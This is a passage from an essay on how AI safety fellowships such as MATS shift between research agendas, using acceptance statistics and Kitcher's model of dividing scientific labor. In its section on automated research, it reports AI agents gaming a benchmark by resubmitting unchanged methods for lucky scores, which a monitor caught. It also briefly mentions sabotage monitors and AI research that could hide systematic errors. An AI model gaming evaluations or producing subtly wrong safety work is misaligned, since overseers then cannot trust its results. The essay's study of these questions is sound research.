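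The new track system has made shifts between research areas harder to see, because interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control now all belong to the Empirical track. If half of the interpretability mentors moved to control next year, the share of fellows in the Empirical track would stay the same.

### Did MATS lead its mentors?

The best way to tell whether MATS led or followed changes of strategy in AI safety is to compare the people who applied to mentor with those it accepted. Winter 2024–25, the cohort in which the rebalancing was most visible, has figures for both.

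Interpretability researchers were 24 of the 87 applicants, or 28%. If MATS had accepted applicants from every area at the same rate, its 38 mentors would have included ten or eleven from interpretability and about eight from oversight and control. It took seven from interpretability and eleven from oversight and control. Selection therefore caused a small shift away from interpretability, with about three fewer mentors there and three more in oversight and control. MATS accepted 29% of interpretability applicants and 49% of everyone else. If the two groups were equally strong, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

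The effect on fellows was smaller still, because the accepted interpretability mentors got larger streams than average. Interpretability ended up with 23% of fellows, compared with 28% of mentor applicants. How MATS selected mentors and allocated places therefore explains about five of the 21 percentage points by which interpretability's share fell after Winter 2023–24.

Most of the fall must have another explanation. Mentors may have moved to other work, or researchers in growing areas may have started to apply. Some interpretability researchers may also have stayed away because MATS had said it wanted fewer of them, in which case MATS was leading in a way the acceptance rates don't show. MATS does seem to have decided on its own to cut interpretability, since staff announced the cut before they had a board of advisers and about a year before DeepMind's team gave up its focus on sparse autoencoders.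 But they thought interpretability was taking up too much of the cohort, which is different from foreseeing that a particular method would disappoint.

MATS is best described as having followed its mentors on interpretability and pushed them a little further in the direction they were going. It clearly didn't lock itself into interpretability, but it may have locked in the field, because the 28 or so interpretability fellows of Winter 2023–24 left with skills and contacts in that agenda. Nanda has said that fellows often, though not always, want to stay in the area they worked on at MATS. If most of them did, the field could still have many more interpretability researchers than MATS would now choose to train.

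The same calculation isn't possible for theory without knowing how many theorists applied to mentor in each cohort, as well as how many MATS accepted. The commenter counted a decline from six theory mentors to two. Applications from theorists could have fallen from twelve to four while MATS kept accepting half of them, in which case MATS was following a change among its potential mentors. But the count would be the same if twelve theorists kept applying and MATS accepted fewer of them, in which case MATS's selection caused the decline.

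## When concentration is right, and how programs can keep options open

Even if MATS did turn theorists away, it may have been right to. If a program spread its places evenly over every agenda, bad agendas would get as many people as good ones, and the field has too few mentors for that.

### The case for concentration

A newcomer who has taken one summer course has little basis for overruling researchers who have spent years watching ideas fail. She also gets more from a mentor who shares her interests. A control researcher may know that someone tried her control experiment two years ago and why it didn't work, but he probably can't help much with a proof about decision theory. Ten people working on control can also reuse each other's code and check each other's results, which is mostly impossible if each has a different agenda.

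Some agendas are also better than others. Once Nanda and his colleagues had found that sparse autoencoders rarely beat simpler tools, sending more fellows to work on them just for variety would have been a waste.

Short timelines seem to strengthen this case, because a slow agenda may not produce useful results in time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative research note, compares scenarios in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing techniques look most valuable in the 2027 scenario.

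But training programs already assume later dates. Our engineer finishes her fellowship in late October 2027 at the earliest. If AI takes over AI research by the end of that year, she will have little more than two months to use her training, apart from whatever she achieved during the program. A program that expects her to have a useful career can't also assume there is no time for slow work.

Slow research might also be useful before anyone finishes it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that people could hand an incomplete agenda to AIs, which would need less judgment of their own if humans had already worked out part of the problem. One commenter replied that short timelines still cut the value of such work by perhaps a factor of ten, because it takes time away from work on current systems. Another thought that AI companies would assign their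 AIs only to research agendas that the companies' leaders respect. Nesov's argument is a good reason to keep a few people on a slow agenda, but it doesn't show how many.

### Kitcher's argument for dividing the work

The classic argument for spreading researchers out comes from philosophy of science. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, with two methods to choose from. They all agree that one is more promising, so they all use it. If only the other method works, they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had tried the other method.

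Kitcher also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physics seemed to rule it out, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, which geologists later accepted.

Suppose 20 researchers can work on either of two agendas, and at most one of the agendas can succeed. With unlimited people, the better agenda would have a 60% chance of success and the worse one 30%. In Kitcher's simplest formula, an agenda with n people succeeds with probability

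p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly the agenda responds to effort. The table sets k at 0.1.

| People on the better agenda | People on the worse agenda | Chance that one succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0 | 51.9% |
| 18 | 2 | 55.5% |
| 13 | 7 | 58.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 56.9% |

The first person on the better agenda adds 5.7 percentage points, but the twentieth adds only 0.9. The twentieth person would add 2.9 points as the first on the worse agenda. The best split is 13 people on the better agenda and 7 on the worse one, and even an equal split is better than putting all 20 on the better agenda.

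Kitcher thought ambition could produce some of this variety. If the people using the successful method all have an equal chance at a prize, some will leave a crowded method because they would have fewer rivals elsewhere. In the example, prize-seekers would settle into a split of 18 and 2, which achieves about half of the possible gain. AI safety seems to offer newcomers less of this incentive. Jobs and useful references are mostly in the large agendas, so someone who leaves one may be worse off even if she has no rivals.

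### When the argument fails

Dividing people is a mistake if the field is very small or the second agenda is much worse. With N researchers, Kitcher's condition for dividing them is

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

In the example, seven or fewer researchers should all work on the better agenda. Twenty researchers should also all work on it if the other agenda's chance could never exceed about 9%.

An agenda may also achieve little until enough people join it. In Kitcher's second formula, progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as more people join. If each agenda needs all 20 people to reach its full potential, putting everyone on the better one gives a 60% chance of success, while the 13–7 split gives 52%. If they need fewer people, dividing can still be best, but one person who moves alone may accomplish almost nothing. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could solve this by moving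 their students with them. A fellowship could do something similar by opening a stream with four or five places.

Urgency also weakens the argument for dividing researchers between views. Suppose there are two incompatible views of what makes advanced AI dangerous, with a 60% chance that the first is right and a 40% chance that the second is. If everyone works from the right view, the field gains 100 units of value, and if everyone works from the wrong one, it loses 100, so committing to the first view is worth 20 on average. If researchers divide, they learn which view is right only if the right one overcomes its current problems, which has a 50% chance. Dividing is then better only if the later answer is worth more than 40. That answer might be worth 80 if AGI is decades away, but only 10 if it is two years away.

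Kitcher's chemists can also tell whether an answer is correct. In AI safety, a small group might solve an important problem without convincing anyone, or persuade the whole field of something false, which makes small bets less attractive. But if researchers can't recognize success, they also have less reason to trust an estimate that one agenda is twice as likely to succeed as another, and Kitcher's argument is strongest when agendas have similar chances of success.

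### Reserved places and advisers who disagree

The most direct way to keep a neglected agenda going is to reserve places for it, as MATS does to some extent with its diversity picks and minimum numbers. If a program with 120 fellows reserved 12 places, it would have to turn away some higher-rated mentors. Kitcher's point about critical mass suggests that three streams of four fellows would usually do more good than 12 streams of one.

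Someone also has to decide which agendas are neglected, and after a few years the people who hold the reserved places will have an interest in keeping them. The program could end each reservation after four cohorts unless someone makes a new case for it.

A program could also let each adviser choose one mentor a year regardless of what the others think. This would help the kind of applicant whom two experts rate 9 and two rate 4. An adviser could use the choice to do a friend a favor, so the program should probably publish who chose whom. The program would also have to accept some choices that most experts consider bad.

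This works only if the advisers disagree. The review article *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* concludes that many benefits of dividing scientific work come from differences among the people who do it. Twelve advisers with the same taste would mostly choose the kind of mentor they would have accepted anyway.

### Fellows who choose their own projects

Fellows who choose their own projects can work on a new agenda before a mentor adopts it. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried this in 2022 with Refine, a three-month program. Conjecture wanted participants to develop "radically different agendas" of their own, but according to its *What I Learned Running Refine*, none of the five did. Two pursued their own ideas, but these were fairly close to established research. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a project in field-building, and one wanted more training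 first.

All five participants said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. But its organizer thought that advertising in the usual places had attracted similar people and left no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had taught participants more about the alignment problem at the start, because he spent a lot of effort connecting their ideas to it. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which explains the thinking behind Refine, warned that newcomers who start on their own have trouble getting feedback.

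Five people over three months is too small a sample to show that the idea can't work, but the result suggests that freedom alone won't produce much variety. A more modest option is to let fellows change mentors. In 2023, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* reported that several fellows had done so when their research interests diverged from their mentors'. But the new mentor needs time for another fellow, so a program would have to leave some places empty to make switching easy.

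### What to train people for when AI does research

Broad training makes it easier for fellows to leave an agenda later. MATS said in the same 2023 post that it told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the problem without simply accepting that view. One month into the in-person program, fellows had to write down which danger their project addressed and how it would help. MATS also invited speakers with opposing views and placed people from different streams together in housing and discussion groups.

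The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS wanted fellows to learn about forecasting, the economics of computing power, and the assumptions behind different agendas. Spending one day a week on this would take a fifth of a fellowship away from research. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much of a fellow's usual work AI can now do.

Anthropic's research from August 2026 is some of the best evidence on this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find ways to train bad behavior out of small language models. Chen did this work as a fellow in Anthropic's program. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five on one problem at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of sticking to the truth).

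Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed one of its own, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. It then saw the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size.

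Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Each agent result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck made it look somewhat better than it was.

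Comparing averages also overstates the difference between the best methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Another test in the study is more relevant to fellowships. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement a researcher's written idea and then improve it, which is roughly what many fellows do with a senior researcher's idea. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, so one month of a MATS stipend would pay for 1,600 hours.

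This lowers the value of training someone only to carry out a mentor's ideas, at least when a benchmark can measure success. But it doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had access to a survey of existing research, and people chose the problems and set the rules. Even with those rules, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

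The result may not carry over to research that is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers might then rely on that work and wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Someone trained only to raise a benchmark score would be poorly prepared to find such errors.

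The agents also tended to repeat what the field had already done. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that were novel enough, the winning method did much better in a separate behavioral test on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. AI could therefore amplify whichever agenda has the largest literature unless people direct it elsewhere.

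AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026, tried to train people to find good research questions. Its organizers expected AI to improve fastest at well-specified problems, leaving people to work out what the problems should be. The 30 participants had no required projects and offered to teach one another through an app. At first, many found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on output. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, but the rating doesn't measure whether they now choose better questions.

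Fellowships shouldn't drop experiments altogether, because people probably need to run some before they can recognize a bad one. Our engineer could spend four weeks building her sabotage monitor by hand, then let agents improve it while she designs tests that might expose its weaknesses. She would finish with skills that are more useful outside control. The case for such a change still rests partly on forecasts. Employers expected technical execution to become less valuable within a few years, but when a commenter asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman said they hadn't explicitly assessed it.

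### Separately funded programs

A small program with its own money can support research that a large one rejects, but it needs its own staff, office and admissions process, and it may not last. Conjecture ended Refine after one cohort, partly because Refine's organizer thought MATS was doing a great job of expanding conceptual research. By late 2025, MATS had much less theory. An agenda that depends on one large program can lose support when that program changes, even if a smaller program once supported it.

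Funders would have to accept some duplication to prevent this. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd complains that grantmakers sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations. That can be sensible when an organization is weak, but it also protects existing programs from competition.

Funders may have more reason than researchers to support slow agendas. Forethought estimates that people who can contribute immediately have the most influence on the risk of AI takeover if AI research is fully automated soon, while money has more influence if full automation comes somewhat later. A funder could therefore pay for a theory program while advising an experienced engineer to work on control.

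### Conditions for reversal and records of alumni

Programs could say in advance what would make them reconsider a pivot. The automatic reversal proposed to 80,000 Hours was too crude, but a program could commit to a public review instead. For example, if MATS expanded control, it could promise to review the expansion after three cohorts and publish how well fellows' monitors had caught new kinds of sabotage. This would take some staff time. The larger danger is that mentors would choose easy tests to protect their places in the program, so someone outside the agenda should write the tests.

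Refine is a small example of a program judged by a demanding standard. Its organizer could have called it a success because participants praised it, but he reported that none of the five had met the original goal. That was only one of his reasons for stopping.

A review would be more useful if programs knew what happened to earlier fellows. MATS could record each person's first agenda and check what they work on one and three years later. If each check took 15 minutes, checking all 631 people once would take about 160 hours, or four working weeks. Some alumni might object to a public list, but totals for each agenda would be enough. The agenda categories would need to be narrower than MATS's current tracks.

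### Moving too fast or too slowly

A field can rush into a mistaken new agenda or stay too long in an old one. Some of these remedies help with one problem and make the other worse. The table compares the two problems.

| Remedy | Rushing into a mistake | Staying too long |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved places | Keep some people on alternatives | Help new agendas, but can protect old ones |
| Advisers' individual choices | Keep unpopular mentors | Can admit new mentors early or keep old ones |
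| Fellows' own projects | Help little if fellows follow fashion | Let fellows leave before mentors do |
| Broad training | Helps fellows question the new agenda | Makes it easier to leave the old one |
| Separate programs | Help if their funders disagree | Add places for new agendas, but can become attached to them |
| Conditions for reversal | Can limit how long a mistake lasts | Help only if old agendas face them too |
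| Alumni records | Show where people are going | Show who has stayed |

A waiting period before every change would be a poor compromise. Fewer people would join a mistaken agenda at first, but in the model above, the waiting period would delay dropping it by just as much. A program could instead add places for a new agenda in stages, with later stages depending on results, and remain free to cut places quickly. Even this would favor established agendas unless they had to pass similar reviews.

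Broad training has the fewest conflicts of this kind, and a program can introduce it without changing its mentors. But a fellow who learns to question her agenda still needs somewhere to go if she leaves it. Training would therefore work best if the program also reserved a few places for such fellows, preferably with mentors willing to take someone whose first project was on a different topic.
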